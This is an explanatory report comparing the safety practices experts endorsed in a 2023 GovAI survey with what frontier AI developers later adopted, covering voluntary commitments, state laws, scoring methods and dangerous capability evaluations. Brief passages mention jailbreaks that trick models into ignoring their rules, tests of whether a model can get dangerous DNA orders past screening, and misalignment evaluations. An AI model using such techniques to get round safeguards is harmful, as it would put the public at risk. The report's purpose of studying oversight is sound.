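# Safety practices experts endorsed in 2023 and what frontier AI developers adopted

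## The 2023 expert survey and the commitments and laws that followed

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could act in ways their developers never intended. Researchers and officials have therefore long argued about what these companies owe the public before, during and after training. Some proposals are technical, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, while others concern how a company is run, such as having a board committee oversee risk.

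In spring 2023, almost no law dealt directly with the safety practices of frontier AI developers, and the field had no agreed list of good practices. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that studies AI policy, tried to start one by asking specialists which practices they would endorse. Its survey recorded expert opinion just before companies and governments began writing such practices into policy, so it is a convenient baseline for what developers did afterwards.

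### The sample

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people to take a survey and received 51 replies, a response rate of 55.4%. They first chose the relevant sectors (AI companies, academia, civil society, and others including government and consulting), then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and finally added some experts who belonged to none of those organisations. They considered people's publications, their roles, and how likely they were to take part. The sample was purposive, meaning that they chose people for their expertise rather than drawing them at random from a larger population.

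The survey was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and the median respondent finished it in 11 minutes. The same invitees could join a one-hour online workshop on 5 May, where the 21 attendees were reminded to fill in the survey. Answers were anonymous, though 33 respondents allowed their names to be published.

Of the 33 respondents who were publicly named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft, although some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there. Others came from universities, RAND, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and, in one case, GovAI itself. Across the whole sample, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at an AI company, so about half were judging what their own employers or close competitors should do. The paper acknowledges that its sample probably favoured people the authors already knew, and that it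 left out safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### The statements and the scale

Each of the 50 statements had the form "AGI labs should ...". The authors defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. By "AGI labs" they meant organisations that aim to build it, namely OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The list predates Elon Musk's announcement of xAI.

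The authors took the statements from four places:

- things individual labs already did, such as assessing risks before releasing a model
- things labs had said they planned to do, such as commissioning audits of models from outside bodies
- proposals in the literature, such as incident reporting and outside audits of a company's governance
- discussions with experts and colleagues

Because of the first two sources, some statements described what a lab was already doing, which complicates any later claim that the companies followed the experts. Other statements described practices that no lab seemed to have. Going by public information, the paper found no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit team at any of the labs.

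Respondents had to rate thirty statements and could choose to rate twenty more, each of which received between 36 and 39 answers. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (-2) through "neither agree nor disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered "I don't know". A statement's mean endorsement is its average score, excluding "I don't know" answers.

Take third-party model audits, meaning assessments of a model by an outside body. Of 51 respondents, 43 strongly agreed that labs should commission them before deploying powerful models, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed. So the endorsement mean is

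(43 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 1 × (-1)) / 51 = (86 + 7 - 1) / 51 = 92 / 51 = 1.80.

Nobody answered "I don't know" there, but many people did further down the list. On whether a lab should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, 4 people strongly agreed, 12 somewhat agreed, 11 took the midpoint, 4 somewhat disagreed, 1 strongly disagreed and 6 did not know. The mean leaves out the 6 who did not know, which gives (8 + 12 - 4 - 2) / 32 = 0.44. The paper's percentages include them, so 16 of 38 people, or 42.1%, agreed. The gap between the two measures is widest for enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk. A quarter of respondents did not know, so the mean of 1.00 is based on 38 of 51 people.

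### Results

On average across the 50 statements, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed, 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score was 1.39. A majority agreed with every statement except the one on notifying other labs, where 16 of 32 respondents agreed even after excluding "I don't know" answers. The table lists the seven statements with 98% agreement and the five with the lowest means, based on figures from Schuett and colleagues.

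| Practice | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Endorsement mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.76 |
| Monitoring systems and their uses | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.75 |
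| Internal review before publishing research | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.69 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 0.90 |
| Notify affected parties | 36 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 39 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 0.72 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 37 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 38 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 0.44 |

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. External red teaming means paying outsiders to look for harmful behaviour or ways to misuse a model. Developers "avoid capability jumps" by not deploying a model much more capable than any existing model.

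Here, 98% means 50 of 51 respondents, so each of the top seven statements was one person short of unanimous agreement. Their order means little, because the standard error of the mean is 0.05 for risk assessment and 0.09 for red teaming, and one respondent moving from "strongly" to "somewhat" shifts a mean by 0.02. The highest and lowest means in the table, 1.90 and 0.44, are clearly far apart. The five statements with the weakest support all concern what a lab owes others when it releases a model: notifying them, letting a rival lab examine the model, or holding it back because nobody else has a comparable one.

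Respondents from the labs agreed with the practices more on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). In *New Survey*, a summary they posted on 5 June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues took this as a sign that the people closest to the technology endorse the practices most.

The data support that reading only weakly. The paper compared the sectors with the Mann-Whitney test, whose U statistic can be no larger than the number of possible pairs between two groups, which is 325 for 25 lab staff and 13 academics. The paper reports 325,295, so the test must have pooled individual ratings and treated each as a separate observation, even though one person supplied up to 50 of them. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the next, so pooling their ratings makes the gap look more certain than a sample of this size allows. A statement-by-statement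 comparison found no significant differences between the sectors.

The labs' higher average support did not extend to every practice that would constrain them, though this pattern is tentative. Lab staff were the most supportive group on letting researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before release (1.22, against 0.33 in academia and 0.17 in civil society). They were the least supportive of notifying a state actor (0.55, against 1.45 in academia and 1.00 in civil society) and of pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36, against 1.91 in both other groups).

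### Abstract statements without dates

The most important caveat is that the authors deliberately kept the statements abstract. They suspect that this raised agreement, but defend it as "a feature, not a bug" because broad support for an idea gives others something to make concrete. A respondent who strongly agreed with third-party audits expressed no view on who should audit, against what criteria or with how much access, so two people who both chose "strongly agree" could disagree about whether a particular company's audit counted.

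The statements also did not specify when developers should adopt each practice. According to the paper, some respondents may have taken a practice to be due immediately, others within three to five years, and others only as AGI approaches. An endorsement from 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a developer without the practice in 2026 is late. The survey did not ask for reasons either, so a low mean might reflect a belief that a practice is a bad idea or only that it is unworkable. The paper raises the second possibility for the statement on notifying other labs.

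The wording also biased a few items. The statement on offering powerful models only through an API (an interface that lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it) asked labs to "strongly consider" doing so, while every other statement said "should". Respondents proposed another 50 practices that were missing from the original list of 50, including protecting whistleblowers and tracking and reporting how far labs' models can automate AI research. American states have since taken up both of these.

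### What followed, from 2023 to late 2026

Schuett and colleagues described a simple model of how practices become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators write the standards into statute. They hoped the survey would help with the second step, and they expected the steps to overlap. The overlap had begun before the survey closed, for on 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. The main events after that were these:

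- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and eight more join on 12 September.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, and OpenAI follows in December.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act.
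- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, in force since January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027.
- 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, in force from the start of 2027.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 18 November 2026: California publishes recommendations for mandatory standards.

The seven companies that made voluntary commitments in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the fact sheet preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised internal and external security testing before release, information-sharing on risks, protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Each of these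 promises closely resembles one of the survey's 50 statements. The companies also promised ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, which the survey had not covered. They made no promise about pausing development, although the survey had asked about it. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on the same terms in a second round, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

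A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised each other and two governments that they would publish one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia among the sixteen, including Zhipu.ai of China. Meta and xAI also signed. More organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page last added names in February 2025.

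Legislators then built on the frameworks the companies had written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve of them and described how the EU and California use them in law. In the EU, a developer whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover models the company uses only internally. A company that breaks its own framework there faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation, and vague frameworks make the question harder because a court can enforce very little when a company has promised only to "consider" a measure.

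SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions before it passed and that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken it.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish safety frameworks, report incidents, and register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois imposes similar duties and adds independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the state rules. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

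The US government kept to voluntary measures. In September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it calls for internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves room for lawmakers to adopt its measures later. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

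Of the five companies named at the outset, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed every voluntary text in full, from the 2023 commitments through Seoul and the EU Code to the accord. Meta refused to sign the Code. xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments and signed only one chapter of the Code, on safety and security.

After the accord, on 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In contrast, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state itself set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap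 the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on the California report, is a named respondent to the 2023 survey.

The legislature has yet to act on these proposals, and Congress had passed no comparable law by the start of December. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, leaving stricter state laws in place. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes, but the Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January.

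## How adoption can be measured

The answers to the 2023 survey are easy to average because every respondent used the same five-point scale. There is no common scale for what companies do, and outsiders see only part of it. To compare developers across the 50 practices, the sections below give each developer an adoption level from 0 to 3 for each practice, based on the strongest public evidence that the developer follows it.

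| Adoption level | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None is public |
| 1 | A written commitment by the developer |
| 2 | The developer's own report that it does this, with detail |
| 3 | Confirmation from a named outside party |

The mark "not observable" replaces a 0 where outsiders could not expect to see evidence even from a company that fully followed the practice. Most security measures fall in this category, because a company that described exactly how it guards its model weights would be helping thieves. A developer that commits to a security measure in writing still gets a 1. The mark "weakened" appears next to a score when the developer has withdrawn or loosened an earlier commitment.

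The levels are ordered, but the steps between them are not equal, so a 2 is not twice as good as a 1. A developer can also skip a level. If it describes doing something it never promised to do, it gets a 2.

### External red teaming as an example

Nearly every respondent to the survey endorsed external red teaming. A developer that had published nothing about outside testers would score 0 rather than "not observable", because companies can describe such tests without revealing much. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched the public documents of 16 companies and found enough evidence of external red teaming for eight of them.

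Level 1 requires a statement that the developer will follow the practice. "We may involve outside experts" would not qualify, because a company that never involved any would still have kept to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made a qualifying commitment in July 2023, when they promised the White House to draw on "independent domain experts" for major releases. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a model outside its scope. xAI did not sign, so a level 1 for xAI has to come from some other document.

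Level 2 requires an account of a completed test, including which model the outsiders tested, what they looked for and what they found. Developers usually put this in a system card, the report they publish with a model. Based on company documents up to December 2024, Wang and colleagues credited all four signatories above with external red teaming.

Level 3 requires the testers, or someone else outside the company, to confirm the test under their own name. A system card that names the testers isn't enough, because it is the developer's own account. A tester paid by the developer can confirm that a test happened, but readers may discount its verdict on the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed developers about this for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asking about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the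 company and commercial dependence on it.

If a developer at level 2 changed "will" to "may" in its policy but continued the testing, its score would become "2, weakened".

The levels don't measure how thorough the testing was. The White House commitments listed several risk areas for red teaming, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves, and Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all of them. Google and Meta could be placed at the same level as those two despite testing for fewer of these risks.

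### Why promises, reports and confirmation stay apart

xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its safety framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Anyone who scored the framework alone would have credited xAI with a disclosure it had not made. They also warn that public ratings may encourage companies to write strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. Adding a promise to a document is cheap.

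A company may also have used a practice that its written framework omits. A 2022 Anthropic paper described open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for problems nobody has listed in advance. Stelling and colleagues use this example to explain why they did not score research papers. They reason that if the practice is missing from Anthropic's current framework, the paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. A written commitment is better evidence that a company will continue a practice than a report that it did so once.

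A company's account of its own conduct can also be too generous. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, which they could do only because the companies had said what they were counting. This is why level 2 requires detail rather than a bare assurance.

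The "weakened" mark records a change in a text, and a developer's conduct may not have changed with it. Stelling and colleagues found that several leading companies had replaced clear commitments with phrases such as "may" or "as appropriate". GovAI's researchers were fairly sympathetic to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company won't follow, but that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how its competitors reacted. Reviewers for the 2026 safety index were more critical of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for loosening their pause pledges, which they called a "moving goalpost".

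Both views have some merit. A promise that a company was never going to keep gave outsiders little protection, but they could quote it back to the company, and in California it may have been grounds for a fine. The mark therefore stays even where the new text is more honest.

Drafts do not count as commitments. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which extra safeguards would apply, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft thresholds. That makes the removal uncomfortable, but it does not count as dropping a commitment because the thresholds were only in a draft.

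### Three existing assessments

Other groups have already scored AI companies on more than one practice. The three assessments below cover most or all of the five developers, and their results look hard to reconcile.

| Developer | White House indicators met, to December 2024 | Safety framework score, October 2025 | Safety index grade, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
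| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | not scored | 16% | F (0.65) |

Wang and colleagues produced the figures on the White House commitments by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scoring all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores. They read the main documents and also ran a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search engine, for every pair of company and indicator. Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed ten months after anyone else, scored lowest with 13%.

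Two of the authors scored each of the 480 pairs separately, with a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but some of it would have happened by chance. If each scorer gave out points at the average rate of 53%, they would agree on about half the pairs without reading anything:

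0.53² + 0.47² = 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.50

The scorers agreed on 75.6% of ratings, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51, which is moderate agreement. They disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company, so the one-indicator gap between OpenAI (25) and Anthropic (24) is too small to be meaningful.

Larger gaps are more trustworthy. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership counted toward one indicator, on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but one indicator is worth only 3.3 points of that 34-point difference. The paper also contains errors. It gives Palantir's score as 36.7% in the text and 47% in the results table, and only the table's figure fits the stated average. These errors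 don't affect the five developers compared here.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced the framework scores. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round in July 2025. For the later round, Stelling and colleagues read the safety frameworks that twelve companies had in place in October 2025 and scored each on 65 criteria. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and 100% for exemplary treatment, with steps at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in between. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones.

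The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion also has a weight within its group. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a table of SaferAI's scores from July 2025, includes four criteria for decision-making. Anthropic scored 25% on having a clear owner for each risk, 0% on a management risk committee, 75% on rules for go/no-go decisions and 75% on escalation procedures, which averages 44%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of risk governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. Each of the four criteria therefore accounts for about 1.6% of the total (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so a company that raised its risk committee score from 0% to 100% would gain only 1.6 points.

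The median framework scored 18%, and eight of the twelve scored 20% or less. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of a framework that matched the best company on each criterion. That is three times the median but only about half of what SaferAI wants. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason not to rely on G42's result.

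The letter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which covered nine companies. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence included company documents, press investigations and outside research, and companies could fill in a 35-question survey. Seven independent experts then graded the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then across the six domains. DeepSeek and Mistral, which are not in the table, got an F, as xAI did.

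Grade changes should be checked against the underlying scores. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Between the editions, the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators, and either change could account for the 0.03-point difference. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is much too large to be explained by those changes, but part of it might be because xAI did not answer the institute's survey, although it had answered for earlier editions.

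### Why Anthropic scores 80% and 34%

Anthropic met 80% of the White House indicators but scored 34% for its safety framework. Most of the difference comes from the criteria the scorers used, rather than from a sharp decline in Anthropic's conduct during the ten months between the two sets of evidence.

The White House commitments fill a three-page document that the companies agreed to sign. SaferAI's criteria adapt risk management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Stelling and colleagues describe them as an aspirational benchmark. The peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching the best performer on every criterion, is 54% for SaferAI. It is 97% in the data from Wang and colleagues, where every indicator was met by at least one company except the one on helping citizens understand the technology. Anthropic scored 34% on SaferAI's criteria, which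 is 63% of the ceiling, and 80% on the White House commitments, which is 83% of the ceiling. Measuring against the ceilings shrinks the gap between its scores from 46 points to about 20, so the difficulty of the criteria accounts for more than half of the gap.

Measured adoption also depends on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for meeting what they considered the minimum acceptable standard, even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point on protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, although its end-to-end encryption prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. SaferAI gives 50% or less for a practice that a company has half worked out. A company that did everything halfway could therefore score close to 100% on Wang and colleagues' measure and under 50% on SaferAI's.

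The scorers also looked at different sources. Wang and colleagues credited anything a company had published, including blog posts, research papers and system cards. SaferAI counted only the framework, partly so that larger companies would not gain an advantage by publishing more.

The lists also differ in content. Four of the 30 White House indicators concern watermarks and other ways to trace audio and images. Many companies met them because they made no audio or image models. Anthropic, whose models produced text, got all four, and without them it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. Three of its six misses were on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which covers activities such as funding climate research or training workers. SaferAI leaves out both subjects and checks whether a company has stated, in numbers, the maximum risk it is willing to impose on society, which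 no company has done.

Even the ranking of developers depends on how adoption is measured. If each of the eight White House commitments counts equally, regardless of how many indicators it contains, Anthropic drops from 80% to 77% and Microsoft overtakes Google. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas the safety index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. They attribute Meta's higher score to its framework, which contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The index also covers safety research, where Google DeepMind does more.

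Checklists that record only whether a company has a policy tend to produce high scores. In an earlier exercise, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 policies from the document *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, and the best company met 82% of them. They published the spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, instead compares the texts of the same twelve frameworks without scoring or ranking them.

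Because the three assessments use such different criteria, their grades cannot sensibly be averaged or converted into adoption levels, but the evidence behind them is more useful. A point from Wang and colleagues can support a level 2 at most, since it comes from the company's own documents. SaferAI's scores bear on level 1 because they cover only written commitments. The index's grading sheets sometimes include confirmation from outsiders, which can help support a level 3.

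### Public documents, honesty and judgement

All three assessments depend on what companies choose to make public. The White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence for most of their promises, so a 0 from Wang and colleagues may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Weight security is the hardest case. The Future of Life Institute considers it impossible to assess because companies rarely disclose it, while Wang and colleagues scored it and gave most companies a 0. They argue that other companies could probably say more without helping an attacker, because at least one company had disclosed something on each of their weight-security indicators. This is a fair reason not to use "not observable" too freely, so the mark covers only what a careful company would have good reason to keep private.

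Scores based on disclosure can also fall while practice stays the same. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies reveal about their models. Its average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Some of the fall comes from indicators and companies that the researchers had added. But if developers are also publishing less, scores based on public documents will underestimate adoption.

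In the 2026 index, all five companies that answered the institute's survey rank above the four that did not, although the lowest respondent, Z.ai (0.88), is only just ahead of the highest non-respondent, Alibaba Cloud (0.87). Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Answering may also raise a company's grade, because the survey gives reviewers more evidence and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. The grades alone can't separate the two explanations.

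Assessors mostly have to trust what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Stelling and colleagues have the same problem when they assess frameworks, because they cannot tell a company with strong internal practices and thin documents from one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. They think only independent auditing would let outsiders do so.

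They also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could set its thresholds for dangerous capabilities too high to catch anything, or commit to an audit and hire an auditor without the necessary expertise, and still score well. Adoption levels, including level 3, have the same weakness because an outsider can confirm that a company follows a poor procedure.

Each assessment also involves judgement, and readers can check some more fully than others. Wang and colleagues released every score with its justification. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, including the passages that led to each score, so a reader who thinks a framework deserved 50% instead of 25% can see where they disagree. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grade confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means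 that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

The three sets of scores above do not reflect what developers did in the second half of 2026. SaferAI's 34% score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The index covers only the period up to 3 June 2026, and the institute still listed that summer edition on its website on 2 December.

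These assessments are not fully independent of each other or of the 2023 survey. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Two of the seven index reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had also answered the survey. Trager is International Governance Lead at GovAI, which ran the survey. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether these two graded differently from the other five.

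## Risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations

The survey's two most strongly endorsed practices, risk assessment before deployment (1.90) and dangerous capability evaluations (1.88), both concern testing a model before release. Respondents supported assessments at other times less strongly. Testing a model again after deployment scored 1.73, and assessing risks before training scored 1.65. Repeating the assessment for a significant update scored 1.14, and assessing risks before using a model inside the company scored 0.97. Seven of the 51 respondents disagreed with the statement on updates, and no statement had more people disagree. Publishing the results of internal risk assessments, with a justification for accepting the remaining risk, scored 1.43.

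Developers now handle most risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations through safety frameworks and system cards. The survey's 50 statements did not include safety frameworks or system cards, though one respondent suggested adding system cards.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework works as a set of if-then rules that require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal version in which each rule pairs a measure of risk, such as a score on a hacking test, with a measure of protection, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. The company derives both from its risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm it will accept, and adds a safety margin because capabilities can appear unexpectedly. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25% on defining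 a risk tolerance, and many thresholds depend on unmeasurable words like "severe".

Developers describe a threat, set a threshold, test the model, judge the result and apply the safeguards the framework requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, covers all five steps.

Anthropic has two thresholds for the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones.

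A model asked for help with a weapon will probably refuse, and testers can't tell from a refusal what it knows. They therefore have to try to elicit the most dangerous performance the model can give. They use a "helpful-only" version without the usual harmlessness training, give it tools such as specialist biology software, and let it reason for longer. For Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of Opus 5.5, Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe the model's knowledge of existing weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also set the model long virology tasks and tested whether it could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening.

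Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, mainly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, one of two versions of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that the other version, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards for general use. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

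The threshold for AI research and development is different because it concerns Anthropic's own work, specifically whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Anthropic found no such doubling and judged Opus 5.5 to be far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. METR (2026) looked at a similar question from outside the company, with 10 business days of access and no payment, but did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

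Companies also disagree about which dangers should have a threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for hacking, so its cyber tests on Opus 5.5 informed a less formal decision to temporarily widen its safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has formal cyber levels, including High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

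OpenAI released Astra 27 days later as its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and, as *Path to Astra* had announced, initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

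Some developers treat a dangerous capability threshold as crossed when they cannot rule it out. Anthropic acknowledged with Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses CB-1, and it applied the safeguards anyway. Meta reasoned the same way about its Muse Spark model and chemical and biological weapons. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't help when weak tests make a developer confident that a model is below the threshold, because the developer then adds no safeguards.

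### What the five developers test

The table summarises the developers' own conclusions about their flagship models as of June 2026, based on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets.

| Developer and model | Chemical and biological | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Uncertain on known weapons, so safeguards apply; below threshold for new ones | Tested, no threshold | Below threshold | Risk "very low" | Tested, no threshold |
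| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | Below High | Tested, no high-severity evidence | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached, critical level not | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Not reported |
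| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Tested, no risk level | Tested, no risk level | Not reported | Tested, no risk level | Only within misalignment tests |

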